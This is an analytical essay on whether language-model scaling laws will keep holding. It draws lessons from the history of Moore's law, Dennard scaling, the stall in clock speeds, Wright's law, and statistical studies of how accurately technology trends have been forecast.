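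Hooker went further in a 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, saying that scaling laws "are broken now". The interviewer noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still sees gains from pretraining. Hooker disagreed with Amodei, but her reason was that nobody was going to make their model four times larger in the next year, even if some gains remained. That is a prediction about what developers will spend, and the scaling laws could still be accurate if it came true.

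Her prediction could also come true without any change in the trend. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model four times larger needs four times as much text, and so 16 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes about 20 months. The larger annual jumps she remembers from a few years earlier happened because spending was growing from a much lower base and the rule used then put most of the compute into model size.

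Hooker agrees with Amodei about reinforcement learning and inference compute. She considers both promising and much cheaper than pretraining. The claim about cost was truer of the early reasoning models than of Grok 4. Hooker and Amodei, whose company sells large models, both have a commercial interest in the matter.

The newest statement on her side is the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published in November 2026. AI100 is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but says that scaling is running into limits on data and compute, which are pushing the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. According to *Stanford's 100-year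 AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

Hooker was one of the 12 panel members, so the report does not independently confirm her view. Its conclusion is also milder than Constantin's headline, since it concerns the supply of data and compute and would hold even if the curve had not bent. The panel did not see a slowdown in AI as a whole. It called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and said the next five will be just as surprising if the pace lasts.

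Others doubt that scaling will achieve what its supporters want. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded his own research company, said in December 2024 that pretraining as we know it would end because there is only one internet to train on. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes his later description of 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, now giving way to an age of research with bigger computers. It also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who does not expect scaling language models to produce human-level AI. The article itself concludes that scaling still works well and that there is "little hard evidence" it will stop soon.

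That verdict is fair but limited. Sutskever and LeCun could accept it, because they object to how much experience these systems need. As Transformer points out, a teenager in Florida can qualify to drive after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. A language model's loss could keep falling along its scaling curve for years without closing that gap, and closing it might require a method whose scaling curve nobody has measured yet.

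Landymore reports that Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian there was a clear possibility of hitting a wall. But Bengio thought it more likely that progress would continue. He was talking about AI progress in general, and the evidence since 2024 mostly supports him. Only a few companies have the data to tell whether scaling up pretraining has contributed as much to that progress as it did before 2024.

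## Semiconductor trend lines: transistor counts and clock speed

Computer chips have a much longer record of extrapolation than language models, and both critics and defenders of scaling cite it. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds many electronic components, mostly tiny switches called transistors. For decades engineers put more transistors on each chip and raised the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. Both trends looked dependable in 2000, but clock speeds levelled off within about five years, while transistor counts kept growing long afterwards.

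### Moore's 1965 forecast

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through only five data points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975. He published the forecast in a trade magazine article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965).

Moore plotted the number of components per chip at which the cost per component is lowest. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so the cost per component falls at first. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and eventually the growing share of failed chips raises the cost again. In 1965 the lowest cost came at 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he projected that it would reach about 1,000 in 1970, with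 each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975.

The numbers are only approximate. Going from 50 to 1,000 in five years is a 20-fold increase, while doubling every year would give a 32-fold increase. The figure for 1975 is close to 2^16, the result of starting with one transistor in 1959 and doubling every year. On that trend line, a chip has 32 components in 1964, so the data covered about one and a half orders of magnitude, and the forecast extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the data.

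Moore also gave engineering reasons for extending the line. Engineers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, so 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch. Wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips, were already an inch or more across. He saw no fundamental obstacle to making every chip on a wafer work. He called the rate "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term but expected it to last at least ten years.

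The ten-year projection nearly held, which is very good for a line through five points. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in that period instead of ten, so the result was about half the projected number.

Extending the 1965 line further would have produced large overestimates. Yearly doubling from 65,000 gives 67 million components by 1985 and 70 trillion by 2005. Intel's Pentium 4 had only 42 million transistors in 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Invention Means Smaller, Speedier Chips* (2001). In August 2004, Intel (2004) announced experimental memory chips with more than half a billion transistors, about 140,000 times fewer than the line gives for 2005.

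### Why Moore changed the rate

Moore himself revised the rate before the slowdown. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959 into three parts. The last column of the table below converts each part into a doubling time.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Increase | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 3.7 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32-fold | 3.2 |
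| Better use of the area | about 100-fold | 2.4 |
| All together | about 65,000-fold | 1.0 |

Moore credited the 100-fold gain to "circuit and device cleverness". Early chips used much of their surface for wiring and for the gaps that isolate components from one another. Designers gradually filled this space with components, and by 1975 little of it was left. The densest chip on his graph, a memory chip holding 16,384 bits, needed no electrical contacts to the individual components inside its array. He thought designers could gain at most another factor of four this way, and only in chips that pass data along in sequence.

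Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines to keep getting finer, since neither was close to a fundamental limit. These two changes alone had given a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. He was a little more cautious and forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

A curve fitted to the total in 1975 would not have shown the bend, because it had not happened yet. The work on broken power laws found that even a flexible equation usually misses a change of slope until the data come close to it. Moore could anticipate this one because he knew what the growth consisted of and which part was running out, knowledge that comes from the engineering and not from fitting a curve.

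The measured quantity also changed between the two papers. The 1965 graph shows the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component, and the 1975 graph shows the number on the most complex chips available. A manufacturer can raise the second number by spending more, so it is a weaker indicator of cost.

The two-year doubling rate held up well. From the first Pentium in 1993, which had 3.1 million transistors, to the Pentium 4 in 2001, transistor counts doubled every 2.1 years on average.

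### Keeping to the schedule

Part of the reason is that companies planned around the trend. Intel described introducing a new manufacturing process every two years as "in accordance with Moore's Law", and the Computer History Museum calls the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy. A company that makes lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, has to start developing them years ahead, so it helps to know what its customers will need and when.

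The industry recorded these expectations in shared roadmaps. In *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, engineers set targets up to 15 years ahead for line widths, voltages, clock speeds and many other quantities, and listed the unsolved problems that stood in the way of each target. One target was to cut the cost per function by about 30% a year. Buyers of computers and phones expected performance to double every two years at the same price, which requires the cost per function to fall by about 29% a year.

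By 2001, two of Moore's three sources of growth were nearly exhausted. The ITRS projected that processors would stay the same size, because larger ones would cost too much and use too much power. It forecast very little gain from better layouts of logic transistors, so nearly all the increase in density had to come from finer lines. It also projected that each new generation of finer lines would take three years instead of two, so its forecast for transistors per processor slowed to a doubling every three years.

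The roadmap's schedule was too pessimistic. It put the 45-nanometre generation in 2010, but Intel announced in January 2007 that it already had working 45-nanometre processors.

More complex chips need more external connections, which raises packaging costs. The ITRS projected that the number of pins would grow 10% a year while the cost per pin fell only 5% a year. At those rates, packaging's share of a product's cost would double over the roadmap's 15 years.

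### Why smaller transistors stayed cool

Heat could have stopped Moore's trend early. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that a chip would eventually melt if engineers kept adding transistors that each gave off the same heat. Moore considered this problem in 1965 and noted that smaller components can run faster at the same power per unit area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the scaling rules in detail, in a paper reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

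Their idea was to shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor κ, typically 1.4 per generation. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the smaller transistor behaves much like the larger one.

The rest follows step by step. Capacitance, the amount of charge a transistor stores per volt, is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer. Area shrinks by κ² and thickness by κ, so capacitance C falls by κ. Current I is proportional to V²/t, where V is the voltage and t is that thickness, and to the ratio of the transistor's width to its length, which doesn't change. So current also falls by κ. To switch, a transistor has to move a charge of C·V, which takes a time of

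C·V/I → (1/κ)(1/κ)/(1/κ) = 1/κ

The clock can therefore run κ times faster. Each switch uses energy proportional to C·V², which falls by a factor of κ³. Power is energy per switch times switches per second, so each transistor's power falls by a factor of κ². But κ² times as many transistors now fit into the same area, so power per unit area, or power density, stays constant.

Most of this effect comes from lowering the voltage. The next table shows what happens if designers shrink the transistors and raise the clock speed by a factor of κ but keep the voltage the same.

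| Quantity | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, C·V² | 1/κ³ | 1/κ |
| Clock speed, f | κ | κ |
| Power per transistor, C·V²·f | 1/κ² | 1 |
| Transistors per unit area | κ² | κ² |
| Power per unit area | 1 | κ² |

With κ = 1.4 and a fixed voltage, the heat from each square millimetre doubles every generation, so after four generations it is 16 times as high.

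Bohr (2007), in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, writes that the 1974 rules became a roadmap for the industry, but designers followed them loosely. According to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. Manufacturers could keep it there because they had switched to CMOS circuits, which cut power about tenfold. Once they had used up that saving, they began to lower the voltage in step with transistor size.

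Even then, chips got hotter as clock speed doubled with each generation. Faster transistors accounted for only about a factor of 1.4. Designers got the rest mostly by dividing each instruction into shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each clock tick. Horowitz and colleagues report that power density rose 30-fold, mainly because of such optimizations. Like the growth in Moore's component count in 1975, the growth in clock speed came partly from a source that could not last, because a tick has to be long enough for some useful work.

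### Leakage

The rules failed because the threshold voltage, the input voltage at which a transistor turns on, could not keep shrinking. Below the threshold, a transistor still leaks a little current. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, at a rate that depends on temperature and is the same for large and small transistors. Horowitz and colleagues give an example in which raising the threshold by about 160 millivolts cuts leakage by a factor of 100, so lowering it by the same amount would increase leakage 100-fold in every transistor, including idle ones.

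Designers also could not hold the threshold voltage fixed and keep lowering the supply voltage, because a transistor slows down as its supply voltage approaches the threshold. From the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s onwards, supply voltage fell slowly or not at all. Dennard, Cai and Kumar therefore reworked the scaling rules for a constant supply voltage in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (2006). The chip technology company Rambus dates the end of the original rules to between 2005 and 2007.

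Leakage was negligible for most of the industry's history. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* says that the original paper ignored it, although Horowitz and colleagues credit Dennard with pointing out in 1974 that not every voltage can scale. So the cause of the break was in the literature about 30 years beforehand, but without a date for when the break would happen. An engineer in 1990 could have known about the problem and still been right to expect another decade of faster chips.

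### The forecasts of 10 gigahertz

In December 2000, when the Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 gigahertz (GHz), or 1.5 billion ticks per second, Intel forecast 10 GHz processors within five to ten years. They would have more than 400 million transistors and run on less than one volt, according to *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (Bekker, 2000). Six months later, Intel (2001) raised the figures to a billion transistors and nearly 20 GHz by about 2007. In August 2001, Intel executive Paul Otellini said the Pentium 4 design itself should reach 10 GHz, according to *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4* (Grevstad, 2001), a report from the company's conference.

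A company has reasons to advertise fast chips, but the roadmap was just as optimistic:

| Year | Clock speed forecast in the 2001 ITRS |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz |
| 2005 | 5.2 GHz |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz |

The forecasters had a good recent record. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) noted that manufacturers were reaching 2.1 GHz, as the 1999 roadmap had projected for that year. Rusu (2001), an Intel engineer, showed a more cautious roadmap with only 2.7 GHz for 2008, but that figure was for signals that cross the whole chip, which are slower than signals within a small part of it.

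Clock speeds levelled off near 4 GHz in the mid-2000s. The roadmap's figure for 2016 was about seven times too high.

Intel's transistor forecasts were much more accurate than its clock-speed forecasts. Its 45-nanometre processors of 2007 had more than 400 million transistors in the dual-core version and more than 800 million in the quad-core version, which matches the forecast from December 2000 and comes close to the one from June 2001. Each time, Intel forecast both transistor count and clock speed, with the same engineers and budget behind both. It wanted 10 GHz as much as it wanted 400 million transistors, which limits how much a self-fulfilling prophecy can explain.

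The clock forecasts depended on the ITRS's expectation that supply voltages would fall as low as 0.4 volts by 2016. If the supply had stayed at 1 volt, each switch would have taken (1/0.4)² = 6.25 times as much energy. A chip with the same power budget could then have run at 28.8/6.25, or about 4.6 GHz, instead of the forecast 28.8 GHz. This result is so close to the real plateau partly by luck, since the calculation leaves out leakage and every change in chip design. But it shows how one wrong input could account for an error of this size.

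Intel's own engineers were already worried about power and heat. In November 2001, five months after the 20 GHz forecast, Intel (2001) announced a new transistor design to reduce both, and said the design addressed barriers the industry had "only recently begun to identify". Otellini later lowered his forecast. DVHardware quotes him expecting 5 GHz from the next version of the Pentium 4 and 6 GHz from its successor, but both figures were still too high.

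### Several cores instead of one fast one

When clock speeds stopped rising, manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two cores at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed, and they use less energy because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. If half the clock speed allows 70% of the voltage, each operation takes 0.7², or 49%, of the energy.

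Extra cores help only with work that a program can split up. If a fifth of the work has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make the program more than five times faster. Higher clock speeds had made nearly all existing software faster without changes, whereas programmers often had to rewrite software to use extra cores. Chips continued to perform more operations per second, but users whose programs couldn't be split up saw little of the gain.

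### Where the lines stand in 2026

For decades, shrinking a transistor made it cheaper and faster and reduced its power use, so people could treat transistor count as a general measure of progress. Engineers who said "Moore's law" often meant speed, which Moore never graphed. Once shrinking no longer brought all these gains together, it mattered which one people measured.

Density is still rising, but more slowly. DonanımHaber's *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası*, a report on the Belgian research centre imec's plans, says that logic density grew about 50% a year from 1998 to 2010 and clearly more slowly after that. Growth of 50% a year is a doubling every 1.7 years. According to Money.bg's *Половин век чиповете се подчиняваха на Закона на Мур за чиповете*, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said in late 2023 that doubling was taking closer to three years. Over a decade, doubling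 every three years gives a tenfold increase, compared with 32-fold for doubling every two years.

There is now better evidence than Gelsinger's remark, which is one executive's impression. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, has been building a database of processors with colleagues at MIT. In *What's next for computing?* (2026), he plots transistors per chip for general-purpose processors from 1975 to 2025 and concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

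Speed and power now improve much less per generation than they did under Dennard's rules. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. Compared with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, the new process offers 10% to 15% more speed at the same power, or 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. Under the 1974 rules, a generation with κ = 1.4 would have cut power at the same speed by 64%.

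Cost has departed furthest from the trend that Moore described in 1965. MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026), which summarizes a report by the consultancy PwC, says that the price of a processed wafer nearly tripled between the 16-nanometre and 3-nanometre generations, while gains in density flattened. When the price of a wafer triples, the cost per transistor falls only if the wafer holds more than three times as many working transistors. Only TSMC and Samsung have mastered large-scale contract manufacturing below 10 nanometres, and Intel is still increasing its output.

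Generation names such as "2 nanometres" no longer measure any part of the transistor. According to DonanımHaber, the planned reduction in the spacing of the finest wires, from about 25 nanometres to about 14, would by itself make chips at most 3.2 times as dense. The 10-fold to 12-fold gain that imec hopes for also requires better layouts and transistors stacked on top of one another, which it expects from 2034. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, gives 2038 for a generation that DonanımHaber dates to 2040, so the exact years are uncertain.

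Much of this is the kind of cleverness that Moore thought in 1975 was nearly exhausted. He was right about flat chips, which were what he had in mind. Stacking makes more room, but Moore argued in 1965 that chips would stay cool because every component in a flat circuit lies close to a surface, and stacking gives up that advantage. Shivam, in *Scaling to stacking, chipmakers look beyond Moore's Law to boost computing*, lists other options already in use, such as joining several small chips in one package or turning a whole wafer into a single processor, as Cerebras does. These products can contain enormous numbers of transistors without making the individual transistors smaller or cheaper.

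In October 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Moore's law had slowed, Dennard scaling had ended and growth in computation per unit of energy had begun to slow, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). Physical limits on computing speed are still about 35 orders of magnitude away, so they do not explain the current slowdown. Data-centre operators are adding computing power by buying more machines. Six of the largest are on course to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure this year, about twice the record they set in 2025.

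## Arguing from semiconductors to language models

Critics and defenders of scaling agree that Moore's law and neural scaling laws are empirical patterns, not laws of nature, but disagree about what follows. In March 2022 Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of current AI, wrote that scaling laws were "mere observations that might not hold forever", much like Moore's law. Marcus (2025) repeats the passage in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* and notes that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made the same comparison in late 2024. Nadella added that some scepticism was healthy.

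Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the argument more precisely in *So far, bigger and bigger language models have proven more and more capable* (2024), where they write that a trendline "contains no clue that it is about to plateau". Their examples are clock speeds in the 2000s and aeroplane speeds in the 1970s, when buyers began to value fuel efficiency over speed. A forecaster with only the speed data would have had no warning in either case. They write that language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or might have none.

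This is a good argument against confidence in a long extrapolation, but it gives no reason to think that the trend will end soon. Marcus called his 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall", and measured capability has risen a great deal since then. By 2025 his main complaint was that scaling alone had not produced human-level AI, but no scaling law had predicted that it would. Narayanan and Kapoor also overreach when they see "virtually no chance" that scaling alone will lead to such AI. If a trendline can't be used to predict its own end, their confidence needs other evidence. Part of that evidence was language models' poor results on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks, but models have since done well on one such test, ARC-AGI.

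They also describe the plateau in clock speed as a business decision, because manufacturers found higher speeds too costly and mostly pointless. Manufacturers had less choice than that suggests, because of heat. The description may fit language models better, since a developer can stop building larger models while the loss curve still predicts their loss accurately.

### The defenders' version

Defenders of extrapolation point to the many people who wrongly announced the end of Moore's law. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, written before GPT-4 came out, makes the same point about AI, arguing that researchers had spent about ten years expecting the gains from larger networks to stop, and the gains had continued. The post also questions why the gains should stop just short of human level if each model solves more reasoning problems than the last.

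A record of survival is real evidence, though it weakens with distance. Suppose we know only that a trend has survived n steps. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, gives the chance that it survives k more as

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

The 2020 compute law covered eight orders of magnitude and GPT-3 extended it by two, so n is 10. The chance that the law holds for one more order of magnitude is 92%, and the chance that it holds for seven more, about ten years of fivefold annual growth in compute, is 61%. The rule is crude because it ignores everything else we know about language models, but it shows how the same record can strongly support a forecast for the next training run and only weakly support one for 2036.

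Defenders also say that new methods take over when old ones stall. *Scaling Laws Open New Dimensions When Old Ones Stall*, an unsigned web page, calls the parallel with semiconductors exact. It says that people who declared Moore's law dead because clock speeds had stalled were tracking the wrong measure, and that AI developers can likewise turn to further training after pretraining, or to video data.

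I think this is a reasonable case for continued progress in AI, but it doesn't defend the fitted curve. If developers have to switch to a new method, the equation fitted to the old one no longer describes what they are building. The critics' argument applies to the curve but not to progress, which can continue after the curve fails. Much of the dispute comes from using the history of semiconductors to support claims about both.

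### Moore's law, Wright's law and scaling laws

Moore's law relates components per chip to the calendar year. It has no term for money, research or production, although the trend depended on all of them. *Scaling Law Skepticism*, an article in the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quotes former TSMC chairman Mark Liu describing Moore's law as "shared optimism".

Wright's law is closer in form to a neural scaling law. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. As an equation,

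cost = B·x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production and B and w are constants. This is a power law with no date in it, just like a scaling law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w for 51 products and technologies. The table below converts a few of their exponents, and those for language models, into the effect of one doubling.

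| Quantity | Exponent | Fall per doubling of production or compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a transistor | 0.849 | 44% |
| Price of solar panels | 0.380 | 23% |
| Cost of beer | 0.235 | 15% |
| Language-model loss above the floor, Epoch AI's refit | 0.178 | 12% |
| Cost of wind turbines | 0.071 | 5% |
| Total language-model loss, 2020 fit | 0.050 | 3% |

The table shows that small exponents are common in industries that kept growing for decades. It cannot show whether AI is a better investment than beer, because a lower loss and a lower cost are different kinds of improvement.

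Wright's law implies Moore's law when production grows exponentially. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −w. If cumulative production grows as e^(rt), where t is time in years, then cost falls as e^(−wrt), a steady percentage each year. For solar panels, w is 0.380 and r is 0.318, so the cost should fall at a rate of 0.121 a year. Lafond and colleagues measured the same rate directly.

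The same step turns a scaling law into a trend over time. With Epoch AI's exponent and fivefold yearly growth in compute, the loss above the floor falls by 25% a year. If compute growth slows to 1.4-fold, as it might once spending reaches a ceiling, the loss above the floor falls by only about 6% a year. Someone who tracked only the yearly change would conclude that scaling had broken, even though both rates follow from the same scaling law.

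Scaling laws rest on better evidence than Wright's law in one respect, because researchers choose the compute for each run and can see what changing it does. Historical production data are harder to interpret because higher production may lower costs, but lower prices also raise demand and therefore production, as Lafond and colleagues note. The Yale economist William Nordhaus warns that estimates of learning from production may be biased upwards, and that they depend on how economists specify the equation.

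Wright's law includes improvements in method, since manufacturers learn as they produce more, whereas a scaling law holds the method fixed and is therefore narrower. Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, calculates that without gains in efficiency, advanced performance could take millennia of training or impossibly large numbers of chips. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, therefore treats Moore's law as an "organizing expectation" that engineers will keep finding such gains. That seems to me the most useful role for Moore's law in this debate. It is relevant to how much compute developers will be able to afford, but hardly at all to the loss they will reach with it.

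### Which AI quantity is the transistor count?

One trend in the history of chips continued and another stopped, so anyone who argues from that history has to decide which trend AI resembles. Training compute is the natural counterpart of transistor count, because companies can keep raising both by spending more and neither is useful in itself.

Clock speed is harder to match to something in language models. Pretraining has worked rather like a faster clock, because a lower loss tended to improve performance on many tasks at once. Reinforcement learning helps most on problems whose answers a program can check, so it is more like extra cores, which speed up only some software. Marcus pointed out in 2025 that companies mostly demonstrated reasoning models on maths and code, and he expected these methods to do poorly on open-ended problems.

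If this match is right, the equivalent of the clock-speed plateau would be a shift from broad gains to gains on selected tasks, with total compute still rising. But the match is only suggestive, because engineers could trace the clock-speed problem to leakage in individual transistors, while nobody has found a comparable mechanism that must stop loss from falling before it reaches the floor. A shortage of text might have a similar effect, but more data could relieve it, whereas engineers could not get a lower threshold voltage by spending more money.

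*Scaling Laws and Likely Limits to AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Because measures of AI differ from what people want from it, developers may be able to keep improving what people want after the measures stall. That is possible, but it also lets a defender compare AI to transistor count and a critic compare it to clock speed. Neither comparison predicts anything unless they choose it before seeing the result.

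### Testing forecasts on many technologies

A larger collection of trends is more informative than one famous example, because a single trend may end without warning. Researchers can use hundreds of old forecasts to measure how often such extrapolations fail and by how much.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues assembled yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Each series covered 10 to 39 years. They tested six equations by hindcasting, or fitting an equation to the data before some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

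Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast accuracy varied much less between equations than between technologies. An equation that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison. More flexible equations had extrapolated better in some of the machine-learning studies, but those researchers could average many training runs, whereas a cost series may have only ten noisy points.

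Wright's law also had an advantage in the test, because its forecasts depend on future production and the researchers used the true figures. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, just as someone using a scaling law has to predict compute. Wright's law and Moore's law nearly tied because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every industry. Nagy and colleagues say they would need more cases where production didn't grow this way to tell the two laws apart.

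They found that errors grow steadily the further ahead they forecast. For example, using solar electricity prices up to 2009, they predicted a price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is 4 times the bottom for the 11-year forecast and about 28 times the bottom for the 21-year forecast.

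### A formula for the error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast the error should grow. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by an average amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K. To forecast τ years ahead, they estimate μ from the last m yearly changes and extend it:

forecast = y + μτ

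The forecast goes wrong for two reasons. Shocks accumulate, and after τ years their total has a variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ is also slightly off, with a variance of K²/m, and multiplying that estimate by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two gives

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The formula for a straight line fitted to training runs did not include accumulating shocks, because each run deviates from the same curve independently of the others. By contrast, a company that misses a year of cost reductions starts the next year from a higher cost, so shocks to its costs accumulate.

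Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. With only six years of data behind each forecast, they could make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Errors grew with distance at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so they added a parameter θ for the link between one year's shock and the next. The variance becomes

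K²/(1 + θ²) · [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

With θ = 0.63, this matched the errors well. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons.

Transistors make a convenient example. Their cost series has 38 years of data, so m is 37, and the paper estimates μ = −0.50 and K = 0.24. An average year therefore cuts the cost by 39%. Putting these values into the formula gives the following forecasts:

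| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times cheaper | 1.0 to 2.7 times |
| 5 | 12 times cheaper | 2.8 to 53 times |
| 10 | 150 times cheaper | 16 to 1,400 times |
| 20 | 22,000 times cheaper | 630 to 770,000 times |

After ten years, the forecast range already spans almost two orders of magnitude. Even the smallest improvement in that range is 16-fold, so it would still have been right to expect much cheaper transistors. The direction is less certain for a technology that improves more slowly. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

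The transistor trend was also unusually steady. Across the technologies in the set, those that improve faster tend to have larger shocks, and the fitted line gives a K of about 0.40 for a technology that improves as quickly as transistors. With that value, the ten-year range widens to between 3.5 and 6,300 times cheaper. Transistors have the smallest shocks relative to their rate of progress among the five fastest-improving technologies, which also include hard drives, memory chips, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. People who use Moore's law as their model for AI are therefore relying on one of the steadiest trends available.

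### Which technologies are in the sample

All these studies probably make technology look more predictable than it is, because the researchers used whatever data they could find, and people are more likely to keep long records of products that succeed. Lafond and colleagues warn that their database comes from curves that were already published.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose about 14% a year. They based this choice on the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Many of the chemical series also come from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crisis raised the price of the industry's raw materials.

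Some trends in the studies do change, and Farmer and Lafond reasonably conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But the data measure cost per unit, and such data could show transistors getting steadily cheaper through the years when clock speeds stopped rising.

No one has run the same test on measures of AI capability, so applying the formula to them is speculative, but it shows why forecasts from short records are less reliable. In the basic model, the best estimate of the underlying rate, μ, is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years between them, so measuring monthly instead of yearly doesn't make it more accurate. Epoch AI's estimate that its capabilities index sped up in April 2024 rests on about two and a half years of data. If yearly shocks to the index behave like shocks to costs, a ten-year forecast from that record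 has about twice the standard error of one based on 37 years. Uncertainty about μ accounts for four fifths of the variance of the forecast from the shorter record.
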